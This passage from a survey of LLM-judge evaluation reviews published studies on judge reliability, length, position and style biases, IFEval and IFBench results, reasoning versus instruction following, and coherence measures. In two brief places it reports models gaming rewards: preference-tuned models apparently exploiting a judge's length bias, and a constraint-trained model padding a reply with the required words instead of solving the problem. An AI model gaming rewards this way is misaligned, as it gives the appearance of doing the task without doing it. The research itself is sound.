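A judge's reliability therefore depends on how much the answers it marks differ in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and calculated a standard reliability coefficient from its verdicts. The judge erred on 4.7% of items, but the coefficient was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 from error-free verdicts on the same answers. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A published reliability figure can be used in the attenuation formula only if the models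 being compared vary about as much as the material it was calculated from.

A biased judge can hide or exaggerate a real link between accuracy and writing quality, and testing on more prompts won't fix this. Suppose accuracy correlates with true quality at 0.6, and the judge gives equal weight to quality and length, which are uncorrelated. If more accurate models tend to write shorter replies, with a correlation of −0.4 between accuracy and length, accuracy will correlate with the judge's scores at (0.6 − 0.4)/√2, or 0.14. If they tend to write longer replies, with a correlation of +0.4, the result will be 0.71.

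### Position

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening prompts twice. This gave pairs of replies that were nearly equal in quality, and each judge saw every pair in both orders:

| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Favoured whichever reply came first (%) | Favoured whichever came second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
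| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

This is a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the two replies apart. Claude-v1's bias was partly towards a name. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders 56.2% of the time.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the advantage of coming first, but it would turn about a third of GPT-4's verdicts on pairs like these into ties. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, at four times the cost. Zheng and colleagues left the examples out of their main tests because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

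Position bias probably has little effect on rankings. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that judging each pair in only one order hardly changed Arena-Hard's results when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Arena-Hard compares every model with the same baseline model, so a fixed order affects them all in much the same way.

### Length

Length is a more serious problem because some models consistently write more than others. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 replies that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so that a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version for 21 of the 23 replies (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it for only two (8.7%). All three judges are now outdated, and the test shows only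 that GPT-4 could usually detect plain repetition.

GPT-4's successor still favoured length in ordinary use. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's reply with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. The baseline's replies stayed the same. These are some of the win rates, before and after a correction for length:

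| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Before the correction, Claude 2.1 was practically tied with the standard GPT-4, but adding one sentence to the prompt put it well ahead.

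The correction comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic[model + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + instruction]

The model term represents the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. ΔL is the difference in length between the two replies, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, as if both replies were equally long.

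For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0, φ is 1, and the model's replies are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The total is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

The correction reduced the relative variation in win rates between the three kinds of prompt from 25% to 10%. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this difference isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short replies, rose 20 places. Open models trained on preferences fell the most, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that some had exploited the judge's bias toward longer replies.

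However, the correction doesn't remove the effect entirely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The regression also can't distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a model's longer replies win because they cover more of what the user needs, the correction may remove some of its real advantage. Dubois and colleagues note that people like long replies too, so close agreement with Arena votes doesn't show that a score is free of length bias.

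Length bias explains the results of Wang and colleagues' experiment much better than random error does, because whether a copy wrote long replies depended on its tuning data, not on the model's knowledge. Correcting for length would probably have helped the FLAN copy but is unlikely to have closed the whole gap, because OpenAI's labellers also disliked the FLAN-tuned model's replies.

### Preference for the judge's own text

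A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether judges prefer their own text. Testing this properly would require rewriting a reply in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

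Choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough to solve the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes "preference leakage", which happens when developers train a model on text written by the judge or a related model. The trained model then writes like the judge, even if it has a different name and maker, and the resulting bias grows with the similarity between the two. This could have affected Wang and colleagues' results, since GPT-4 judged some copies that had been trained on its own replies.

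*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used judges from Microsoft, Google and 01.AI to score five models from other families, so no judge scored a model known to be related to it. The models had answered questions from a Reddit forum, and the judges rated how relevant each answer was and how well it reflected the views in the discussion. For comparison, they also rated answers taken from a different question. The judges agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.85), but they barely distinguished between the five models.

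Half of the ratings were for answers to the wrong question, which any competent judge would mark down, so the judges' close agreement is weak evidence that they could agree on which of two reasonable answers was better. Length can also distort automatic scores. In the same study, BERTScore precision, which measures similarity to people's answers, appeared to rank the models, with a largest standardised difference of 0.63 between any two, but this fell to 0.09 after the researchers controlled for length.

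### Style, errors and the overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues studied which qualities an overall verdict depends on. They changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge compared replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Most of the models they tested were differently tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Averaged over four judges, the correlations between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion were:

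| Criterion | Correlation with overall score (Pearson) |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, so the top row doesn't show that the judges cared only about style. A separate analysis of one judge's verdicts found that correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. The judge may have formed a general impression and then given the preferred reply good marks for style. A correlation can't show whether the preference or the judgment of style came first.

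In a more informative experiment, the researchers changed the top-scoring model's replies in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making every reply sarcastic reduced the model's score by 96%, and making every reply as concise as possible reduced it by 63%. Adding a factual error to each reply reduced it by only 13%, and making the vocabulary repetitive reduced it by 8%.

These changes weren't equally large. The sarcastic versions mocked the user throughout, while the wrong versions each had a single altered fact. In one long plan for a chatbot, for example, the altered advice was to make sure that data is *not* in a consistent format. The judge's instructions also called for a friendly tone, so there was reason to penalise sarcasm. The penalty for brevity is harder to defend, because the same instructions listed conciseness as a virtue and told the judge not to favour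 longer replies. Some of the shortened replies may have lost useful detail, though.

Not every surface feature raised the judge's score. When the researchers added real but often irrelevant references to the replies, the score fell by nearly half, and the judge's output often described the references as unnecessary.

Feuer and colleagues also compared judge scores with tests that have known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into three scores, for knowledge, instruction following and safety. The knowledge score includes multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but also maths and coding. The table shows three models before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better:

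| Tuning data | Preference training | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Before | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu | After | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | Before | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | After | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | Before | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | After | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

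The judge's score rose in all three cases, more than doubling in two, while knowledge scores fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie. For UltraChat, the paper's appendix gives a different safety score after training, 46.8, which would be a decrease.

Across the six models, judge scores correlate at −0.62 with knowledge, −0.58 with instruction following and −0.18 with safety, but with so few models, any of these correlations could be due to chance. The paired changes are better evidence, and they show that a judge's score can more than double without any gain in knowledge. The replies may still have deserved the higher scores, because they could have become clearer or more complete. None of the 19 benchmarks was designed to measure that, and only the judge assessed the replies as a whole.

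Another comparison in the same paper bears more directly on whether judges are to blame. For eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues correlated two collections of tests with known answers, HELM and LiveBench, with both human votes and judge scores:

| | Chatbot Arena (people) | Arena-Hard (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Test scores correlated more strongly with people's votes than with the judge's verdicts, as we'd expect if the judge were weakening the link. Random error in the judge could explain most of this difference. Arena-Hard and the Arena correlated at 0.81, so if the judge's scores were people's preferences plus noise, HELM's correlation with them should be about 0.68 × 0.81 = 0.55 and LiveBench's about 0.53. LiveBench's actual correlation is close to this prediction. HELM's is lower, but with eight models its 95% interval runs from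 about −0.4 to 0.9.

Feuer and colleagues caution that their results come from a single judge-based benchmark and may not hold for others. Because of cost, they used a small model to make and judge most of the altered replies.

### Judges without a reference answer

A judge can also miss errors because it doesn't know the answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*, on subjects where correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 hard questions with long-form answers. One question gives the prices, coupons and maturities of two bonds and asks for their yields. Experts then marked 1,200 replies as correct or incorrect. The replies came from various models answering these questions and a difficult part of MT-Bench.

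LLM judges matched the experts better than the other automatic methods did. But without a reference answer, they agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an answer written by an expert largely solved this problem. Zheng and colleagues' maths test had a similar result, and Chandak and colleagues found that the strongest judges without a reference mostly erred by accepting wrong replies.

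This kind of error probably weakens the link between accuracy and judge scores. When a judge can't answer a question correctly, it can score a confident wrong reply as highly as a right one, so more accurate models get too little credit. The problem is worst for the newest models, which may be more accurate than the judge.

Detailed criteria don't completely stop judges from being too lenient either. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a list of what each answer should contain. It still gave credit for 10.4% of the elements that were missing, while overlooking only 0.1% of those that were present. The missing elements often had a decoy in their place, a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim.

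### Consistency and validity

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted LLM judges faster than they have checked what the judges measure. They borrow the social sciences' distinction between reliability, which is how free scores are from random error, and validity, which is whether scores reflect the intended quality. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Most research on judges has tested whether verdicts stay the same when the question is repeated or the layout changes. To show validity, researchers usually report a correlation with human ratings, which is useful only if those ratings are valid.

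One example is SummEval, a set of summaries that people rated for fluency. Raters had to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and to score five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Later papers used the same ratings to test LLM judges but changed the task. One defined fluency differently and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A third gave no definition. If an LLM judge in such a study disagrees with the human raters, the reason may be that it was given a different task.

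They also cite evidence that judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so separate scores for each may not measure separate things. Their position paper is based on a selective review, and it shows that the case for judges' validity has gaps, not that the judges are invalid. *LLJ Cards* (2026) responds to similar concerns with questions for researchers to work through before relying on a judge.

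*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested reliability and validity separately by giving seven LLM judges texts with small edits. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the quality being judged, so the verdict should have moved in the direction human annotators chose. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping the verdict the same and 0.319 for changing it. They tended to detect when a claim covered more cases, as when "some patients" becomes "all patients", but usually missed when a claim became more certain, as when "may cause" becomes "causes". A judge like this would be very consistent and still give nearly the same score to a careful model and an overconfident one.

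*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) similarly reports a study in which the judging setup passed every test involving identical replies but failed both strict tests of whether its verdicts were useful. Zheng and colleagues had seen something like this in 2023, when judges that correctly called two identical replies a tie still rated the padded lists higher.

Newer judges aren't always consistent either. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) introduced a program that rewrites replies and checks how a judge's score changes. The score should stay the same when a reply is paraphrased, given extra blank lines, or made longer or shorter with the same content, but it should change when the content is reversed. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (replaced by Opus 4.5 on one benchmark) as judges. None was robust on all four benchmarks.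 Three of the benchmarks included layout tests, and on two of those the judges did worst when only the layout had changed.

Three of the benchmarks needed only a yes or no. The judges were much steadier on the two of these that used short replies than on student essays, which they scored from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of paraphrased essays, but each test had just ten essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Missing the exact score also matters less if the judge is only slightly off. Across the essay tests, the judges' scores correlated with the expected ones at between 0.90 and 0.96, and their average error was less than half a point, which would usually be accurate enough for ranking models.

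Some judges had more trouble with subtle faults. When the researchers edited records of AI agents' work to include rule violations, three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Llama 4 Maverick was generally the most reliable judge and cost far less than the others.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If people label some of the replies, a researcher can estimate how often the judge errs and adjust its results. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for pass-or-fail verdicts. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of bad replies that the judge flags as bad, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Then

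flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true share of bad replies

A judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 will flag 24% of model A's replies if 20% are bad, and 31% of model B's if 30% are bad. This shrinks the gap from ten points to seven, so random error will hide it more easily, but the judge still ranks the models correctly. Correcting for the TPR and FPR recovers the original figures.

Feng and colleagues use this relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Their test raises the standard of proof to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which can be large. Suppose people label 100 replies and the judge labels another 10,000. If 20% of the replies are bad, only 20 of the human labels can be used to estimate the TPR. With the judge above, the corrected failure rate would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 points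 using the 100 human labels alone. With a better judge, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, it would fall to about 2.5 points. They derive exactly how good a judge has to be for the correction to be worthwhile.

The correction can still fail if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model B writes in a polished style, so the judge catches only 50% of its bad replies instead of 80%. It will then flag 22% of B's replies and 24% of A's, making B look better even though it is worse. Applying a single pair of error rates to both models would keep them in the wrong order. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for error rates that vary between groups of replies. But to correct for a bias towards one model's style, people would have to label enough of each model's replies to estimate its error rates separately, so using the judge would save much less labelling.

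## Instruction following and coherence measured directly

Researchers can measure some parts of writing quality without a judge. If a user asks for a reply of fewer than 100 words, a program can count the words, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Checks like this can show whether classification accuracy predicts at least one part of writing quality. Researchers can also measure coherence without an overall verdict on quality, but those measures are cruder.

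### How IFEval works

The most popular test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can verify. The 25 types of instruction include word limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, and writing entirely in capitals. It excludes requests such as "write with a funny tone", because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

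Suppose a prompt asks for a barbecue invitation and adds three instructions. The model opens with "Sure, here's your invitation:" and then writes an invitation that does everything the user wanted.

| Instruction | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word "garden" at least twice | Pass | Pass |
| Use no commas | Fail (there is one after "Sure") | Pass |
| End with the exact phrase "See you on Saturday." | Pass | Pass |

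Under strict scoring, the model gets two out of three at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level, where it has to follow every instruction to get any credit. Loose scoring repeats each check on eight versions of the reply: the original and seven made by removing the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold text, or some combination of these. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes. Here, removing the first line removes the comma, so the model gets full marks at both levels. Loose scoring can be too generous, since cutting a line may bring an overlong reply under its word limit.

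Under strict scoring in 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of IFEval's instructions, and it followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. Programs check these instructions more reliably than LLM judges do. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which adds instructions to IFEval's prompts, found that GPT-4o gave inflated scores as the judge.

However, IFEval only measures whether a reply has the right form. The reply "Garden garden. See you on Saturday." would pass all three checks above but be useless as an invitation.

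### Unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction. They wrote 58 new types for a benchmark called IFBench and attached them to 300 prompts from real users. One instruction is to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another is to write every Nth word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

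Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints, so overfitting can't explain all of the gap. Their training experiments are better evidence that models learn these skills narrowly. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range.

They also trained models on such constraints with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded the model for each constraint it satisfied. These are the results for three versions of Tülu 3 8B, all tuned from the same base model:

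| Version | MMLU accuracy (%) | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example replies | 65.9 | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then trained on preferences | 68.7 | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then trained on constraints | 66.4 | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

MMLU accuracy would be a poor predictor of the scores in any of the other columns. The first and last versions differ by half a point on MMLU but by 19 points on IFEval.

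The two measures of writing can also move in opposite directions. Constraint training raised the IFEval score by 11 points but took 12 points off the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares replies. In an extreme case, a Qwen2.5 base model that went straight into constraint training scored 87.8% on IFEval and 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

One published reply shows how this can happen. The prompt was a maths problem about pricing flowers, and the answer had to include the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview", run to at least 972 words and contain highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the five words in bold and never tried to solve the problem. Adding a second reward, from a model trained to predict people's preferences, mostly fixed this. The win rate recovered to 31.6% and the IFEval score was still 86.1%, but the IFBench score fell back to 30%.

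### Accuracy and IFEval scores in the same models

The best source of paired scores is the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran IFEval, MMLU-Pro and four other tests on every model. *AI Cartography* (2026) counts 4,287 models submitted by March 13, 2025.

In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a model with one general factor to the leaderboard's scores. The factor had a correlation of 0.95 with MMLU-Pro and 0.59 with IFEval, and it explains 91% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores but only 34% in IFEval scores. The product of the two correlations, about 0.56, is the correlation the model implies between the tests. At that level, ranking models by MMLU-Pro would put roughly 69% of pairs in the right order for IFEval.

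The link is weaker for the leaderboard's other multiple-choice tests. Federiakin's estimates imply correlations with IFEval of about 0.4 for GPQA and 0.25 for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Models that scored higher on MuSR than their general level would predict tended to score slightly lower than predicted on IFEval. Federiakin suggests that some developers tune for strict compliance and others for open-ended reasoning.

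The leaderboard mixes base models with tuned ones, which probably lowers these correlations, because base models tend to follow instructions less well than their knowledge would suggest. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists leaderboard scores for chat models only, alongside their Chatbot Arena ratings. Among the nine with the highest Arena ratings, MMLU-Pro and IFEval correlate at 0.38. Without Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which has a middling MMLU-Pro score and by far the lowest IFEval score, the correlation is 0.76. Nine models are too few to settle the matter.

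*KITE* (2025), a Korean study, reports a similar result. Across ten tuned models, instruction following had a correlation of 0.50 with a Korean version of MMLU, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

Some of the uncertainty comes from IFEval itself. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, had four tuned models answer every prompt 50 times:

| Model | Average MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Average IFEval score (%) | Gap between best and worst IFEval runs (points) |
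|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.4 | 80.2 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.0 | 71.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.1 | 71.1 | 8.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 36.3 | 49.8 | 5.6 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests. However, Qwen is seven points more accurate than the smaller Llama but no better at following instructions. In a single run, either model could have scored several points higher than the other.

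Two other studies help explain why the link is only moderate. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a measure of how efficiently models represent ordinary web text predicted their scores on maths, reasoning and factual tests, but not on IFEval (correlation 0.07). A measure of how much they had learned about people's preferences, which happens mostly during tuning, predicted all of these scores, including IFEval. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that tuning on a smaller, better set of examples improved scores on knowledge tests, while tuning on the full set gave the best IFEval scores. Accuracy and instruction following therefore seem to depend on different parts of training, and a developer can improve one without the other.

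### Does training for reasoning weaken instruction following?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them worse at following instructions. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 maths problems with one to three checkable constraints each, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

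The researchers then trained four small models to reason. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average maths accuracy (%) | Problems with every constraint met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| Worked solutions from a stronger model | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.4 | 10.5 |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 24.8 | 14.5 |

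Maths accuracy rose and instruction following fell in every case. The evidence for the fall is weaker than this suggests, because three of the models started at around 10% on instruction following and lost at most about two points, which is within sampling error.

The results Fu and colleagues report for 23 models give a correlation of 0.77 between maths accuracy without constraints and the share of problems on which a model met every constraint. Better reasoners were therefore usually better at following instructions, although Fu and colleagues write that models which reason more effectively often struggle to comply. Training a given model to reason could still make it worse at following instructions. Compression and tuning showed the same difference between comparing models and changing a single one.

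Models seldom solved a problem and met its constraints at once. The researchers cite this as further evidence of a trade-off, but doing both would be rare even if the two were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 32% of the constrained problems and met every constraint on 17%, so it would do both on about 5% by chance.

Their experiments with reasoning length are more convincing. Making a model reason for longer steadily lowered its compliance, perhaps because the instruction was further from the answer. Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its maths accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

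The effect extends beyond maths. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that prompting models to reason first lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

Other results are more mixed. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) ran IFEval on models that let the user switch reasoning on or off, so nothing else about the model changed. With reasoning on, all five Qwen3 models scored 0.6 to 3.5 points lower. Three of four Hunyuan models scored 1.5 to 3.3 points higher, and the fourth stayed the same. In the largest drop, the model passed 45 prompts it had failed without reasoning and failed 64 it had passed, and even that difference could by itself be chance.

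These averages are small because larger gains and losses partly cancel out. Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning the whole reply, such as counting or structure, and hurt with those that a single stray character can break. Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Reply length accounts for part of the loss on the second group, which shrank from 8.5 points to about two when replies with and without reasoning were of similar length.

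Reinforcement learning can also improve instruction following if that is what it rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues showed this on IFEval and IFBench, and in *VerIF* (2025) the gains extended to most constraint types not covered in training. The damage in MathIF therefore probably comes from rewarding only the right answer and the long reasoning this encourages.

None of this directly shows that higher classification accuracy weakens instruction following. In MathIF the model writes its own answer, so maths accuracy measures correct generation rather than classification. The results are relevant to multiple-choice tests only if the same training also raises scores on those tests.

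### Measuring coherence

A text can satisfy every checkable instruction and still be hard to follow. The usual coherence failures in long texts are repetition, contradiction and drifting off topic.

Repetition is the easiest to measure. A program lists every run of n consecutive words and calculates

repetition = 1 − (number of different runs / total number of runs)

The sentence "the dog ran and the dog ran home" has seven two-word sequences. "The dog" and "dog ran" each occur twice, so two of the seven are repeats and the score is 0.29. Long texts reuse more phrases than short ones, so the texts compared should be of similar length. This measure can detect damage that test scores don't show, such as the repetition in Mistral's text after Shrestha and colleagues removed a single layer.

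Contradictions are harder to find. The usual tool is a model trained to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A story of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs of sentences, so a model that wrongly flags 1% of them would report about 50 contradictions in a consistent story. It may also flag sentences that are both true at different times, as when a character locks a door and later opens it.

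Researchers can't use a simple formula to measure whether a text stays coherent, because that depends on what the writer was trying to do. They can instead give the model an outline and check whether the text follows it, or have human readers or an LLM judge read the whole piece.

*RAVEL* breaks long-form writing into four tasks: writing a piece from scratch, expanding an outline, filling in a missing passage, and revising a draft in response to criticism. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each task to bring the LLM judge's scores in line with human judgment. The benchmark, C3EBench, has 1,258 items in Chinese and English, based mostly on professional fiction, essays, reports and contracts. Filling in a passage is the most direct test of coherence, since the new text has to fit what comes before and after it. Most of the 14 models did well when the instructions were detailed and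 struggled when they had to work out what was needed from the surrounding text.

The researchers also had one model plan and criticise while another wrote. A strong planner raised a weak writer's success by 39%, but a strong writer could not make up for a weak planner. If long texts depend this much on reasoning, tests of reasoning may predict their quality better than tests of factual recall. This is a guess, because planning an essay is very different from choosing from a list of answers. The judge's scores also cover general quality, so a low score could reflect dull prose rather than a contradiction.

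### A benchmark without a judge

Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025), in *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*, returned to the approach behind BLEU, which counts the strings of text an answer shares with reference answers. A single reference can't cover all the ways of wording a good reply, so they used 1,000 for each of 50 questions in Japanese. For each question, three large models each wrote a million candidates. The researchers then filtered out answers with known errors or very unusual strings and kept a representative set of answers, each about 100 characters long.

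The benchmark gives each reply three scores:

- Fluency is how common the reply's strings of one to ten characters are in the reference answers.
- Truthfulness is the share of its three-character strings that occur with a frequency of at least 0.5% in the references, on the theory that rare strings are often errors.
- Helpfulness is the share of required terms it includes. For a question about superconductivity, these are "temperature", "resistance", "zero" and "magnetic".

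Replies longer than 100 characters lose credit, so padding doesn't raise a model's score. Each prompt includes 20 solved examples, which lets the benchmark score base models too.

The average of the three scores correlated at 0.99 with GPT-4o's ratings of answers to the same questions. Its correlations with two other tests of Japanese, a version of MT-Bench and the Nejumi leaderboard, were lower but still above 0.7 across 37 models. These lower figures are a better guide to how well the benchmark predicts performance on other tasks, because the 0.99 came from ratings in which GPT-4o had a sample answer to compare with, and from models that ranged from very weak to very strong.

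The method also measures less than the names of its scores suggest. Putting a reply's sentences in the wrong order would change only the strings that cross from one sentence to the next, so its fluency score would hardly drop. Two sentences could contradict each other and both be made of common strings. A 100-character reply also has little room to become incoherent. Imajo and colleagues accept that the method works only for questions with a narrow range of good answers, and that it doesn't yet cover tasks such as brainstorming or long conversations.
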